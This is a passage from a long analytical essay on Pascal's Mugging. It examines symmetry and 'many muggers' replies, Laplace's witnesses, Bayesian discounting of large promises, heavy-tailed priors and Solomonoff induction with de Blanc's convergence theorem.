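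The mugger got around the original function by having Pascal agree that each friend was as credible as a mugger working alone, however many friends there were. This might be reasonable for two friends, but with 2⁸⁴ of them it means finding a total of about 1.6 × 10²⁷ days as believable as 84. Pascal would still need a reason for his original function, such as a belief about how much people in alleys give away on average, but he wouldn't need another reason for each new person in the alley.

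The original function still fails if the friends will deliver as many days as they can, instead of all or none, as does any prior that falls only in proportion to the promise. If we ignore Pascal's doubts about the Boss, that offer is worth 1 util when x is about 1.44 million. Pascal could avoid this by choosing a faster-falling function before meeting anyone.

Even with a fixed prior, Pascal could make mistakes in applying it. In Russell's simplest example, half of all muggers have a probability of 10⁻¹⁶ of being honest, given how they look, and the other half have a probability of 10⁻²⁰. Pascal can't tell them apart, so he guesses at random. Whatever he guesses, the average probability is about 5 × 10⁻¹⁷. The mugger hears the guess and offers a reward that would have an expected value of 1.5 utils if the guess were right.

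If Pascal guesses 10⁻¹⁶, the mugger offers 1.5 × 10¹⁶ days, which are really worth about 0.75 utils, so Pascal should plan to refuse. If he guesses 10⁻²⁰, the mugger has to offer 1.5 × 10²⁰ days, worth about 7,500 utils. Pascal should therefore plan to pay only the muggers who seem especially dishonest. He finds this bizarre, but it follows from letting the mugger set the reward according to a guess that is unrelated to the mugger's honesty.

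Russell also explains why people may tend to overestimate small probabilities. Suppose the true probability is 10⁻¹⁵, and Pascal is as likely to guess ten times too high as ten times too low. The average of 10⁻¹⁴ and 10⁻¹⁶ is about 5 × 10⁻¹⁵, five times the true figure. Pascal should therefore scale down his estimates of what offers are worth. But this, like any extra scepticism, only means that the mugger has to promise more.

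### The stranger's reply

As Pascal reaches for his wallet, a Mysterious Stranger steps in and asks how anyone knows that the others in the alley are working with the mugger. Perhaps one of them will give Pascal 1,000 quadrillion days of bliss for keeping his wallet. The mugger calls this outlandish, but he has already argued that anything possible should have a non-zero probability.

The Stranger's point is that Pascal has to compare paying with refusing, and he has been counting strange rewards only for paying. Let s(n) be the probability that he receives n utils if he refuses. His net gain from paying is then

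n × (q(n) − s(n)) − c.

If s(n) equals q(n), paying simply loses him c, whatever the mugger promises. The delivery probability can even have a floor.

Hiller and Hasan call this the "many muggers" response, after the objection to Pascal's Wager that there are many possible gods, some of whom might reward people for not believing. The Stranger grants that Pascal's choice can affect how likely a strange event is. The wallet is more likely to grow wings and land in the mugger's sink if the mugger takes it home. But if Pascal keeps it, it is just as likely to land in Pascal's sink. Each unlikely result of paying is matched by an unlikely result of refusing that has the same probability and value. The mugger tricks Pascal into noticing only the results of paying.

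Because the sums may be infinite, the result can depend on how Pascal pairs the possibilities. Suppose there are infinitely many on each side, each worth a millionth of a util in expectation. If he pairs them off in order, none are left over. But he could set aside two million from the paying side and still find partners for all the rest, and paying would then come out 2 utils ahead. Pairing only possibilities that have the same probability and value prevents this.

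Hiller and Hasan don't recommend ignoring small probabilities. Their Pascal counts the slight risk that driving his car will make the world worse, because the chance that it will make the world better is even smaller. The mugger objects that one can divide any large risk into tiny ones. He might knock Pascal out in exactly 10 seconds plus one quadrillionth of a second, or plus two quadrillionths, and each possibility has a negligible probability. Pascal steps back anyway. Moving away makes each blow less likely without making any matching set of blows more likely, so he has no reason to discount them.

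### Inventing an opposite

*Does this solve Pascal's Muggings?*, a post by Sanjay on the Effective Altruism Forum, proposes a similar test. Sanjay ignores an argument for doing something if it supports doing the opposite equally well. In Bostrom's case, he imagines an "anti-mugger" who will give Pascal 100 quadrillion utils for refusing.

Several commenters replied that the mugger in the alley is more credible than an anti-mugger Sanjay has invented. Sanjay answered that he could compensate by giving the anti-mugger a larger reward. But then, as one commenter said, nobody could justify anything by its expected value. Someone about to donate to an animal charity could imagine a demon who would torture everyone on earth if the donation went through, badly enough to outweigh any benefit. The mugger could also raise his own promise, returning the argument to a contest over who can name the higher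 number. To avoid this, Pascal has to use the probabilities and rewards he actually expects from refusing, instead of choosing them to produce a tie.

Another of Sanjay's examples is set in the land of Utopi-doogle, where a prophet who has never been wrong predicts that the country will probably explode, killing everyone. The people can prevent this by all stamping the correct foot at once, but nobody knows which foot it is, and the wrong one may destroy the country instantly. Sanjay would ignore a politician who wanted everyone to stamp their left foot, since this is as likely to destroy the country as to save it. A commenter pointed out that if the country has a 70 to 90% chance of exploding anyway, an even chance of survival is a great improvement. Stamping is then worthwhile even though its good and bad results are equally likely, because doing nothing is worse. Similarly, Pascal can't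 dismiss the mugger just because paying might bring a punishment as easily as a reward. He also has to consider what might happen if he refuses.

### How exact the balance must be

Yudkowsky had already considered the many-gods reply in his 2007 post. When all the rewards are infinite, he wrote, it is easy to argue that they cancel, because infinities are "featureless and blank". When the rewards are finite, any difference between the probabilities of opposite possibilities remains, and the agent must multiply it by the reward.

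Opposite possibilities need only roughly cancel to defeat the offer in Bostrom's dialogue. Pascal values the promised 10¹⁸ days at 100 utils before he considers the rewards for refusing. If those rewards are more than 99% as likely as the mugger's, paying gains him less than 1 util, so he keeps his wallet.

The balance has to be much closer for larger promises. Suppose q(n) is 10⁻¹⁶ and s(n) is lower by just one part in 10²⁰, so that the difference between them is 10⁻³⁶. If the mugger promises 10³⁸ days, Pascal's expected gain is

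10³⁸ × 10⁻³⁶ = 100 utils, for a payment of 1.

He pays, even though the two probabilities agree to about twenty significant figures. In *Pascal's Muggle*, Yudkowsky says that for 3↑↑↑3 lives the balance would have to hold "down to the log(3↑↑↑3) decimal place". If 3↑↑↑3 is written as a tower of threes, that number of decimal places is about as large as the same tower with one three removed.

The difference might also favour refusing, in which case Pascal would keep his wallet. But Yudkowsky told a commenter in 2007 that this was the same problem. If the figures above were reversed, Pascal would give up 100 happy days to avoid handing over a wallet worth one happy day.

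Hiller and Hasan have a partial answer to the demand for exactness. Their Stranger allows that some of these possibilities may be objectively more likely than others, but says that Pascal has no reason to expect more from one side than the other. Two people behind a curtain are almost certainly not exactly the same height, but for someone who knows nothing that distinguishes them, the expected value of the first person's height minus the second's is exactly zero. Pascal can likewise expect equal rewards from paying and refusing without believing that the objective probabilities balance exactly.

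But once a listener has any information that distinguishes the people behind the curtain, the expected difference in their heights is unlikely to be exactly zero. If one of them speaks in a deep voice, the listener should expect that person to be slightly taller.

Commenters on Yudkowsky's post disagreed about when opposite possibilities cancel. One pointed out that typing QWERTYUIOP might cause vast suffering outside our simulation, but nobody avoids typing it, because nothing links it to suffering rather than to anything else. Another agreed about the typing but said that the mugger's threat was at least slight evidence. Yudkowsky doubted that the possibilities would cancel even in the typing case. Saving the universe by typing and destroying it by typing are different hypotheses, and there is no reason to expect a program to calculate equal probabilities for them. A single extra bit in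 the description of one would make the probabilities differ.

### Whether a mechanism breaks the symmetry

The philosopher Derek Shiller, commenting on *Does this solve Pascal's Muggings?*, argues that the mugger's word gives him a small advantage over any mugger Pascal invents. Some philosophers think that hearing someone say something is always a reason to believe it, though perhaps a very weak one. Even if Pascal thinks they are almost certainly wrong, he shouldn't be completely sure. Suppose he gives them a one in a billion chance of being right, and that if they are right, the mugger's word makes a reward for paying 1% more likely. Paying then has an advantage of one part in 10¹¹. With q(n) at about 10⁻¹⁶, Pascal pays for any promise above 10²⁷ days.

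Hiller and Hasan think the mugger's promise is evidence against him, since a being with such powers would have little need for Pascal's money. This could make rewards from unseen benefactors more likely than rewards from the mugger. But then the opposite possibilities wouldn't cancel either, and Pascal would have a strong reason to refuse instead of no reason to pay.

A mugger who claims a mechanism usually also explains how the payment leads to the reward. With ordinary mechanisms, such an explanation clearly breaks the symmetry. A patient who refuses a drug is less likely to benefit from it than one who takes it, and Hiller and Hasan's rule gives the right answer here because the benefit has no equally likely opposite possibility. Bostrom's mugger also offers an explanation by calling the deal foreign trade. If that is true, Pascal's payment gives him a reason to reward Pascal that he wouldn't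 have if Pascal refused.

Pascal can think of an explanation for the opposite case, such as a powerful being who tests whether people can resist muggers and rewards those who do. But this being has different powers and motives from the Operator, and nobody in the alley has mentioned him, so nothing makes the two stories equally likely.

A claimed mechanism breaks the symmetry, probably in the mugger's favour. One commenter in 2007 said that people keep their word more often than chance would predict. Another objected that we can't apply generalisations about people to someone who claims powers from outside the Matrix. The reply was that such a being is still a person of some kind, so the correlation between what they say and what they do should be weaker but still above zero. This is plausible, and even a weak correlation would break the symmetry.

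If rewards for paying are more likely than rewards for refusing by a fraction d, the mugger has to promise more than c / (q(n) × d). With Pascal's probability of 10⁻¹⁶ and d = 1/1000, he has to promise more than 10¹⁹ days instead of 10¹⁶. Partial cancellation therefore works like extra scepticism about magic, and the mugger can overcome either by promising more.

Pascal is protected from every offer only if the difference between q(n) and s(n) stays below c/n. The two probabilities could each stay above a floor, but they would have to get closer together as the mugger promised more. Hiller and Hasan give no reason why naming a larger number should make the mugger's words weaker evidence about which choice brings the reward.

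## Whether a larger promise is evidence that the speaker is lying

A larger number might make the mugger less credible. If people decide by multiplying probabilities by payoffs, they will give their wallets to whichever mugger names the biggest number, so every liar has a motive to name a bigger one than his rivals. As the promise grows, it becomes almost certain that the mugger chose it to outbid someone, and the probability that he is telling the truth approaches zero.

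This outbidding argument doesn't depend on how hard it would be to supply the promised days. Even if an Operator's magic worked as well for a quintillion days as for one, the size of the promise could still be evidence that the man in the alley isn't an Operator.

### Laplace's witnesses

The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace used a version of the argument against Blaise Pascal himself. In *A Philosophical Essay on Probabilities* (Laplace, English translation 1902), he imagines an urn of 1,000 numbers. Someone draws one, and a witness who lies one time in ten announces that it was 79. A truthful witness would say 79 one time in 1,000, and so would a liar who picks at random among the wrong numbers. The announcement is equally likely from a liar or an honest witness, so the probability that it is true stays at 9/10.

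Now suppose the witness has bet on 79 and, when another number is drawn and he lies about it, he names 79 one time in nine. The probability that he is telling the truth drops to 9/120, or 0.075. The draw is as improbable as in the first case, but he is now more likely to name 79 when he lies.

Laplace then turns to witnesses who say that God has promised them an immense number of happy lives. He compares them to a witness who announces the highest of N numbers in an urn, and assumes that a liar would name the highest number half the time. If f is the probability, before the witness speaks, that he will lie, the probability that the announcement is true is less than

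1 / (1 + N × f/2).

Multiplying by N lives gives an expected payoff of less than 2/f, however large N is. Laplace lets N become infinite and finds that "infinity would disappear from the product", which removes the argument for believing the witnesses.

Bostrom's Pascal needs exactly this rate of decline, but here it results from drawing at random from the urn. A truthful witness announces the top number one time in N because every number is equally likely to be drawn. A genuine Operator chooses his promise rather than reporting a draw, and he has a good reason to make it large. Pascal has just told him that his probability is 10⁻¹⁶, so even an honest Operator has to offer more than 10¹⁶ days to get the wallet.

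### Why an Operator would want ten livres

Hiller and Hasan doubt that a being with magical powers would need Pascal's money. They base this doubt on the mugger's request, not on how much he promises. In a footnote, they state the point using Bayes' theorem and conclude, against Bostrom and Yudkowsky, that the mugger's testimony shouldn't raise Pascal's credence in what he says.

Suppose Pascal gives any stranger a 10⁻¹⁵ chance of having such powers. He thinks that one ordinary stranger in a million would make this offer, but only one Operator in a trillion would. The likelihood ratio is one in a million, so his credence in the powers falls to 10⁻²¹ once the mugger makes the offer. If a mugger with the powers has a one in ten chance of keeping his promise, he has to promise more than 10²² days, compared with 10¹⁶ before the update.

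The mugger can overcome this discount by raising his offer, because the discount is the same for every large promise. A being who could supply a million happy days would already have no use for 10 livres, so a promise of 10¹⁸ days doesn't make the request more suspicious. The footnote gives Pascal a good reason to start from a lower probability, but not to lower it again when the mugger raises his offer.

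### How listeners treat interested speakers

Experiments confirm that people often ask why a speaker chose one piece of evidence over another. *A Pragmatic Account of the Weak Evidence Effect* (Barnett, Griffiths and Hawkins, 2022) tested this with a game called the Stick Contest. A judge must decide whether five hidden sticks, each between one and nine inches long, average more or less than five inches. Two contestants can see the sticks, and each may show the judge one. The first earns a reward if the judge decides the sticks are long, and the second if the judge decides they are short.

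The 723 participants whose answers counted first looked at an example set of 2, 4, 7, 8 and 9 inches and said which stick each contestant would show. They then acted as judges and marked their belief on a scale from 0 to 100, where 50 meant no change. About two thirds (485) had expected contestants to show their strongest evidence. Weak evidence, such as a six-inch stick from the contestant arguing for "long", made these participants less likely to believe the contestant's side, and their average judgment was 34.7. For the other 238, who had expected weaker evidence, the average was 50.1.

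The first group reasons soundly. If the contestant would have shown a nine-inch stick if there were one, but shows a six-inch stick, there probably isn't a nine-inch one. But this effect works against the outbidding argument, because it discredits the weakest claims. The game also differs from the mugging in that contestants could show only real sticks, so a long one was always good evidence, while a mugger can name any number he likes.

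A closer comparison is the game in *Designing and detecting lies by reasoning about other agents* (Oey, Schachner and Vul, 2022). A sender sees the truth and reports it, truthfully or not, to a receiver, who can accept the report or call it a lie. Bigger lies earn the sender more if the receiver accepts them, but they are less plausible. Participants took into account what was common in the game's world, both when lying and when calling out lies. Senders also tailored their lies to what they thought the receiver believed, even when they knew the receiver was wrong. Someone who lies this carefully doesn't just name the largest number he can think of. Bostrom's mugger starts by offering to double Pascal's money, and moves on to quadrillions of days only when he knows the probability Pascal will multiply them by.

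In *Inferring truth from lies*, Oey and Vul propose two conditions under which a listener can work out the truth from a lie: the listener knows which way the speaker wants to mislead him, and bigger lies are worse for the speaker. Pascal's situation meets the first condition but not the second. Saying "a googol" is no worse for the mugger than saying "ten", so the size of the number doesn't show how far he was willing to go to mislead Pascal.

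Real listeners may also be less suspicious than these models suggest. The Berlin School of Economics describes a communication game by Grabova and colleagues (2023) in which listeners who thought the speaker expected to be believed trusted him more, when they should have trusted him less. This doesn't affect what Pascal ought to do, but it weakens any argument that relies on people naturally discounting big promises.

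### How fast the discount must grow

Whether the outbidding argument protects Pascal depends on two probabilities. Let g(n) be the probability that a genuine Operator would name the number n, and l(n) the probability that a liar would. By Bayes' theorem, hearing n multiplies the odds that the mugger is genuine by g(n)/l(n). If p is Pascal's probability, before he hears a number, that the mugger is genuine and will deliver, then for small p the expected payoff is about

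n × p × g(n)/l(n).

This stays below the price c for every n only if g(n)/l(n) falls at least as fast as 1/n. Since l(n) is a probability, it is at most 1, so g(n) would have to be less than c/(p × n) even if every liar named the same number.

Take a promise of a googol (10¹⁰⁰) days. Suppose half of all liars would name a googol, while only one genuine Operator in a million would. The likelihood ratio is then 2 in a million, so Pascal's probability drops from 10⁻¹⁶ to 2 × 10⁻²². That is a severe discount, and the expected payoff is still

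10¹⁰⁰ × 2 × 10⁻²² = 2 × 10⁷⁸ utils, for a payment of 1.

The offer is worth about 10⁷⁸ times what Pascal would give up for it. To refuse it, he would have to think that fewer than one genuine Operator in 10⁸⁴ would promise a googol days.

The claim that the mugger's credibility "approaches zero" is therefore too weak, because it leaves out the rate. Suppose Pascal divides his probability of 10⁻¹⁶ by the number of digits in the promise. The result approaches zero as the promise grows. But a googol has only 101 digits, so if the mugger promises a googol utils, the division lowers the probability by only about two orders of magnitude, and Pascal still expects about 10⁸² utils.

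 Pascal still expects about 10⁸² utils.

Liars can make a number less credible by promising it often, but they can't do this for every number. Pascal is safe at every n only if liars name each n with a probability greater than p × n × g(n)/c. Over all n, the liars' probabilities add up to 1, and the values of p × n × g(n)/c add up to p/c times the average promise that genuine Operators make. Liars' promises can therefore protect Pascal at every n only if that average is below c/p, which is 10¹⁶ days on his figures. If one genuine Operator in a million promises a googol days, the average is at least 10⁹⁴ days.

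The outbidding argument therefore works only for someone who already believes that genuine Operators make modest offers. It would be odd to be sure of that, since even an Operator who typed six random symbols from a keyboard of 100 would promise 3↑↑↑↑3 days about once in a trillion tries.

Some versions of the argument add that if a threat is large enough, paying the mugger is more likely to cause the disaster than refusing, because he is almost certainly only trying to outbid others. Testimony can be evidence against what it asserts. In Laplace's example, a witness who tells the truth four times in ten reports which of two numbers was drawn from an urn, and his naming one makes it less likely that it was drawn. But doubting the mugger's story doesn't by itself support the reverse story, which needs its own mechanism and motive. If Pascal reversed every extravagant claim, a mugger could get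 his wallet by promising him 3↑↑↑3 happy days for keeping it.

### A promise as a noisy estimate

In *Why we can’t take expected value estimates literally (even when they’re unbiased)* (GiveWell, 2011), Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, treats a claim as a measurement that may be badly wrong. He concludes that a larger promise can have a lower expected value, without asking whether the speaker is lying.

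His example is a website that ranks beers. It gives each beer ten imaginary reviews at the site's average score of 3.66, then adds the real ones. A beer with one five-star review scores 3.78, and a beer with a hundred five-star reviews scores 4.88. Likewise, a rough estimate of what a charity achieves should stay close to what charities usually achieve until there is better evidence.

For the mugger, Karnofsky uses a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve. Pascal's experience of life gives him a prior for the value of an action, with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of 1. Someone then claims that an action is worth X, but so roughly that the true value could easily be 0 or 2X. The error therefore has a standard deviation of X. When both curves are normal, the adjusted value is an average of the prior mean and the claim, each weighted by one over its squared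 spread:

(1 × 0 + 1/X² × X) ÷ (1 + 1/X²) = X / (1 + X²).

A claim of 1 has an adjusted value of 0.5, a claim of 10 about 0.1, and a claim of 100 about 0.01. Raising the claim above 1 lowers its adjusted value. Karnofsky likes this result because he thinks a threat to harm one person should carry more weight than a threat to harm 100, and far more than a threat to harm 3↑↑↑3.

The result depends on how quickly the error grows. If its spread stayed at 1, the adjusted value would be half the claim, and the mugger could raise it as far as he liked by promising more. If the spread grew with the square root of X, the adjusted value would level off just below 1. The adjusted value falls only when the spread grows faster than the square root of X.

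It depends even more on the normal prior, under which Pascal considers large payoffs almost impossible before the mugger speaks. That prior gives an action a probability of about 10⁻²³ of being worth more than 10 standard deviations, and about 10⁻²¹⁷⁴ of being worth more than 100.

### Heavy tails

A distribution has a heavy tail if the probability of very large values falls more slowly than any exponential curve. The two priors for capped mechanisms are examples. In both, the possible values are powers of 4. The probability of a value of at least n falls roughly as 1/n in the first prior below and as 1/√n in the second. The table keeps Karnofsky's assumption that the error is as large as the claim and counts one standard deviation of his prior as one util.

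| Claim | Adjusted value, normal prior | Prior falling as 1/n | Prior falling as 1/√n |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 0.001 | 18 | 87 |
| 1,048,576 | 0.000001 | 33 | 2,900 |
| 4²⁰ (about 1.1 trillion) | about 10⁻¹² | 63 | 3 million |

With the 1/n prior, the adjusted value grows slowly, with the number of digits in the claimed number, while with the 1/√n prior it grows with the square root of that number. Karnofsky later said that the crucial question was whether the prior probability of an impact of at least X falls faster than X rises, and the table is consistent with his view.

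The adjusted value grows faster still if the error is proportional, meaning that the estimate is wrong by some factor that doesn't depend on its size. Suppose the true value is 10ᵏ with probability 0.9 × 10⁻ᵏ, for k = 0, 1, 2 and so on. The estimate is equally likely to be a tenth of the true value, exactly right or ten times too high. After an estimate of X, the possible true values X/10, X and 10X have relative weights of 10, 1 and 0.1. The adjusted value is therefore

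(10 × X/10 + 1 × X + 0.1 × 10X) ÷ 11.1 = 0.27X

for any estimate of 10 or more. A prior that falls with the square of the value lowers this to 0.11X, which still grows in step with the claim.

Companies that test new features on some of their users have good reason to think this way. According to *On Post-Selection Inference in A/B Tests* (2019), when the prior has a heavier tail than a normal distribution, larger observed effects need less adjustment, and breakthroughs need almost none. *A Decision Theoretic Approach to A/B Testing* (2017) gives the intuition: if outliers are much more common in the prior than in the measurement noise, an extreme result probably reflects an extreme effect.

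*Simple proof of robustness for Bayesian heavy-tailed linear regression models* (2025) traces the study of such conflicts back to papers by Dawid (1973) and O'Hagan (1979) on what happens to a conclusion as an outlying observation moves further from the rest. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove two results that fit the mugger well, although their subject is the training of language models. They consider a score that is the sum of a true value and an independent error. If the error has a sufficiently light tail and the true value has no upper limit, the expected true value grows without limit as the score rises. If the error has a heavy tail and the true value a much lighter one, even an enormous score leaves the expected true value where it was before.

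In the second result, "much lighter" means that the probability of a true value above t, divided by the probability of an error above t, falls faster than 1/t. This closely resembles the condition on g(n)/l(n), with errors in place of liars. A mugger's errors have a heavy tail, since a lie can be any size. Pascal still needs a reason to think that real payoffs have a much lighter tail.

How well a normal prior fits depends on the mechanism. The extra days that a drug provides depend on the sum of many small bodily effects, and such sums tend to follow a normal curve, so Karnofsky's normal prior is a reasonable approximation. Private fortunes have a much heavier tail, though none can exceed the wealth of the world. Control of a simulation is the worst case for a normal prior, because Pascal can't infer from his experience of ordinary actions how rare its largest payoffs should be.

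### Objections to the adjustment

The normal prior also does badly with charities, the subject it was meant for. Vaccinating children in poor countries can save lives hundreds of times more cheaply than typical life-saving programs in rich countries. Yet a normal prior gives a charity less than one chance in ten thousand of being four standard deviations better than average, and less than one in a hundred billion of being seven better.

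Karnofsky's prior is also very hard to correct. If a coin always landed heads when an action was worth 100 standard deviations, and was otherwise fair, most people would be convinced the action was worth that much after a few dozen heads in a row. Someone with Karnofsky's prior would need about 7,200 heads in a row before he thought a value of 100 as likely as a value of 0.

Another objection is that a reader who makes this adjustment may count the same doubts twice. An estimator who lowered a figure because it looked too good to be true has already used a prior, so a reader who lowers it again for the same reason goes too far. This matters for careful estimates of what charities achieve, but it doesn't support the mugger's claim, because the mugger hasn't lowered the figure to account for those doubts.

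Coverage Critic (2019) objects to the method more generally, in a discussion of the optimizer's curse. Under this curse, the option that looks best tends to turn out worse than expected, because people are more likely to pick an option whose value they have overestimated. Karnofsky and Luke Muehlhauser, then a research analyst at the Open Philanthropy Project, had both recommended Bayesian adjustments for problems of this kind. Coverage Critic replies that such adjustments are often unrealistic where people understand their uncertainty poorly, and that it is a mistake to express all uncertainty as precise probabilities.

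Pascal can't be certain that the normal prior is the right one. Karnofsky partly anticipated this in the GiveWell post, where he admits that it is hard to justify a prior formally, that nobody knows which group of actions to take the average from, and that he trusts his intuitions more than his framework. If Pascal gives the 1/√n prior just a 1 in 10,000 chance of being right, a claim of 4²⁰ utils is worth about 300 utils to him, and he hands over his wallet.

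## Whether a prior over every describable mechanism can shrink fast enough

Pascal doesn't know which prior is right, and he can't predict which mechanism the mugger will name. So he could give some probability to every mechanism that anyone could describe precisely, and more to those with shorter descriptions. Ray Solomonoff published a way of doing this in 1964.

### Program lengths and probabilities

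Solomonoff's method treats a precise description as a program for a universal computer, a machine that can simulate every other computer. The Kolmogorov complexity of x, written K(x), is the length in bits of the shortest program that makes this computer print x. A string of a million zeros has low complexity because a short loop prints it. For a record of a million coin tosses, almost certainly no program is much shorter than one that copies out the whole record, so its complexity is about a million bits.

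We can define a prior by tossing a coin for each bit of a program. A given program of b bits then comes up with probability 2⁻ᵇ, and the prior probability of x is the total probability of all the programs that print x. No complete program is the beginning of another, so the probabilities of all programs sum to at most 1. *The Algorithmic Regulator* (2025) gives the exact form of the complexity penalty as a theorem: up to constant factors, the prior probability of x is 2⁻ᴷ⁽ˣ⁾.

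The prior is attractive because someone who uses it can learn almost anything. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction*, measures a predictor's loss in bits, one for each halving of the probability it gave to what actually happened. A mixture that gives a hypothesis an initial weight of w loses at most log₂(1/w) bits more than that hypothesis does. If the true hypothesis starts with a weight of 2⁻³³², Pascal loses at most 332 bits more over his whole life than if he had used that hypothesis from the start.

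Nobody can calculate the prior. Sterkenburg traces the reason to an argument by the philosopher Hilary Putnam. Suppose a program could learn to predict every computable sequence of bits. A second program could run the first and always print a bit to which the first gave a probability of at most one half. The resulting sequence is computable, but the first program never learns to predict it. Each universal computer also gives a different Solomonoff prior, and *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (2022) points out that none of these infinitely many priors is computable, though algorithms can approximate them.

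The mugging would still be a problem even if Pascal knew the exact probabilities. In *Pascal's Muggle*, Yudkowsky explains why the prior works for predictions but not for decisions. No hypothesis can give an observation a probability above 1, so a hypothesis with a weight of 10⁻¹⁰⁰ can't shift a prediction by more than 10⁻¹⁰⁰. But the payoff it describes can be arbitrarily large, so it can still change a decision.

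### A googol and a googolplex

Yudkowsky's estimate of 332 bits for a Matrix Lord reduces the expected value of a googol lives to about one life. Describing the number adds a few more bits. In the table, the mechanism takes 332 bits, the number takes another 20, and the mugger always delivers if the mechanism is real.

| Lives promised | Prior probability | Expected lives |
|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁰⁰ (a googol) | 10⁻¹⁰⁶ | 0.000001 |
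| 10¹¹⁰ | 10⁻¹⁰⁶ | about 10,000 |
| 10 to the power of 10¹⁰⁰ (a googolplex) | 10⁻¹⁰⁶ | 10 to the power of (10¹⁰⁰ − 106) |

Yudkowsky writes that a mugger needs at least two exponentiations to overcome the complexity penalty, as in a googolplex. The middle row shows that one is enough, because the 332 bits stay fixed as the promise grows and the mugger can write the exponent 110 almost as briefly as 100. A mechanism of 1,000 bits would only raise the promise he needs to about 10³¹⁰ lives. Yudkowsky is right that the penalty handles Bostrom's 10¹⁸ happy days and stakes on the scale of the 10⁸⁰ atoms within range of our telescopes.

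### Three attempts to get the decline for free

Some people have hoped that a simplicity prior already makes large promises improbable enough, without an extra penalty for size. Writing a number n in binary takes about log₂ n bits, and a penalty of log₂ n bits multiplies the prior probability by 1/n.

For most numbers this is correct. There are fewer than 2⁹⁰ programs shorter than 90 bits, so these programs can produce fewer than one in 1,000 of the numbers below 2¹⁰⁰. A typical number n has no description much shorter than its own digits, and its prior probability is at most about 1/n.

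But the mugger picks a number that is much easier to describe than a typical number of its size. *Notes on Pascal’s Mugging* mentions a 475-byte (3,800-bit) C program by Fabrice Bellard that computes the prime number 2⁶⁹⁷²⁵⁹³ − 1, which has over two million digits, in a few seconds. A penalty of 3,800 bits removes only about 1,100 digits from the expected payoff. Even if Pascal's universal computer needed another million bits to interpret C, the expected payoff would still have about 1.8 million digits.

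A second argument uses the rule that the probabilities of mutually exclusive outcomes can't add up to more than 1. Let p(n) be the probability that a payoff is exactly n utils. There are infinitely many possible payoffs, so it seems p(n) has to shrink at least as fast as 1/n.

If p(n) never rises as n rises, it must shrink at least as fast as 2/n. Each number from n/2 to n then has a probability of at least p(n), and there are at least n/2 of them, so p(n) can't exceed 2/n. However, the probability axioms allow p(n) to rise. A prior can skip nearly all numbers and put its probability on a few very large ones. For example, it can assign probability 2⁻ᵏ to a payoff of 10 to the power of 10ᵏ, for k = 1, 2, 3 and so on.

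| k | Payoff in utils | Probability | Contribution to the expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10¹⁰ | 1/2 | 5 × 10⁹ |
| 2 | 10¹⁰⁰ | 1/4 | 2.5 × 10⁹⁹ |
| 3 | 10¹⁰⁰⁰ | 1/8 | 1.25 × 10⁹⁹⁹ |
| 100 | a googolplex | about 8 × 10⁻³¹ | a googolplex with about 30 zeros removed |

The probabilities add up to exactly 1, and the expected payoff is infinite. Solomonoff's prior gives these numbers even more probability. A program that calculates 10 to the power of 10ᵏ for any k needs only k as input, and specifying k takes about 2 log₂ k bits. The probability therefore falls no faster than 1/k², apart from a constant factor, and 1/k² shrinks much more slowly than 2⁻ᵏ.

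Gwern suspects that these numbers are favoured only because of our notation. Our mathematical language has a short name for 3↑↑↑↑3, but other languages might need 3↑↑↑↑3 or more symbols for it. He suggests that if we averaged over all languages, the long encodings would balance the short ones. The average program for 3↑↑↑↑3 would then be 3↑↑↑↑3 bits long, so a number's complexity would equal its size. He presents this as an intuition and invites others to formalise it.

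The invariance theorem is an obstacle to making the prior shrink fast enough. As stated in Müller's *Stationary Algorithmic Probability*, the theorem says that the complexities two universal computers assign to the same string differ by at most a constant, which depends on the computers and not on the string. This is because each computer can imitate the other. If 3↑↑↑↑3 has a 100-bit program on one computer, and a second computer needs 10,000 bits of instructions to imitate the first, then 3↑↑↑↑3 has a program of at most 10,100 bits on the second.

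The constant can be very large. Müller takes a natural computer and a string of a million random bits, whose probability on that computer is about 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰. He then modifies the computer so that the program 0 prints this string and every other program has to start with a 1. The new computer is still universal, but the string now has a probability above 1/2. Pascal could therefore choose a computer on which 3↑↑↑↑3 is extremely hard to describe. But he has to choose before he hears the offer, and the mugger can then name a number so large that the constant makes no difference, such as two 3s with a million arrows between them.

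Averaging also requires a way to weight the languages. Müller looked for a natural one, based on the idea that strange computers should be hard to imitate. He considered a computer that reads random bits and turns into whichever computer those bits make it imitate. If this random walk visited each computer for a stable share of the time, the shares could serve as weights. But Müller constructed a series of universal computers in which each turns into the next with a probability that rises rapidly towards 1. The walk can therefore move along the series and never return, so there are no stable shares. He argues that any other attempt to remove the dependence on the choice of computer will face a similar ambiguity, because one can always rename the outputs.

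Averaging over languages would not help, even with agreed weights. Pascal's probability for a number is the weighted average of its probabilities under each language, not 2 to the minus the average program length. Suppose he gives a weight of one in a million to a language with a 100-bit program for 3↑↑↑↑3. His probability for that number is then at least 10⁻⁶ × 2⁻¹⁰⁰, or about 8 × 10⁻³⁷. However long the programs in the other languages are, those languages can only add to this amount, since no probability is negative.

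### De Blanc's theorem

Peter de Blanc proved that the difficulty is much more general. His *Convergence of Expected Utilities with Algorithmic Probability Distributions* (2007) models the world as an unknown function. The agent puts in a whole number, which stands for an action, and gets back another, which stands for what it observes. So far it has tried only finitely many inputs.

The agent's hypotheses include every computable function that fits the results so far, each with a positive probability. A computable rule must also give a positive lower limit for each hypothesis's probability, using the number assigned to its program. Solomonoff's prior meets this condition because anyone can calculate such a limit from the program's length in bits, even if nobody can find the exact probability of the function it computes.

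The agent's utility depends on the output. It must be unbounded in a way that an algorithm can detect, which is true of every unbounded computable utility function. For an input k that the agent hasn't tried yet, the expected utility is the sum of

p(f) × U(f(k))

over all hypotheses f.

All possible programs can be numbered 0, 1, 2 and so on. Let B(x) be the largest output of any program from 0 to x that halts when given k. De Blanc compares B to the Busy Beaver numbers, which measure how much a program of a given size can do before it halts.

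B exceeds every computable function at infinitely many values of x. Suppose instead that some computable function were at least as large as B for all but finitely many x. Adding a large enough constant to it would give a computable function F that is greater than B everywhere. By a theorem of Stephen Kleene, a program can use its own number in its calculations, so some program, numbered p, ignores its input and prints F(p). By definition, B(p) is at least as large as anything program p prints, so B(p) ≥ F(p). This contradicts the assumption that F is greater than B everywhere.

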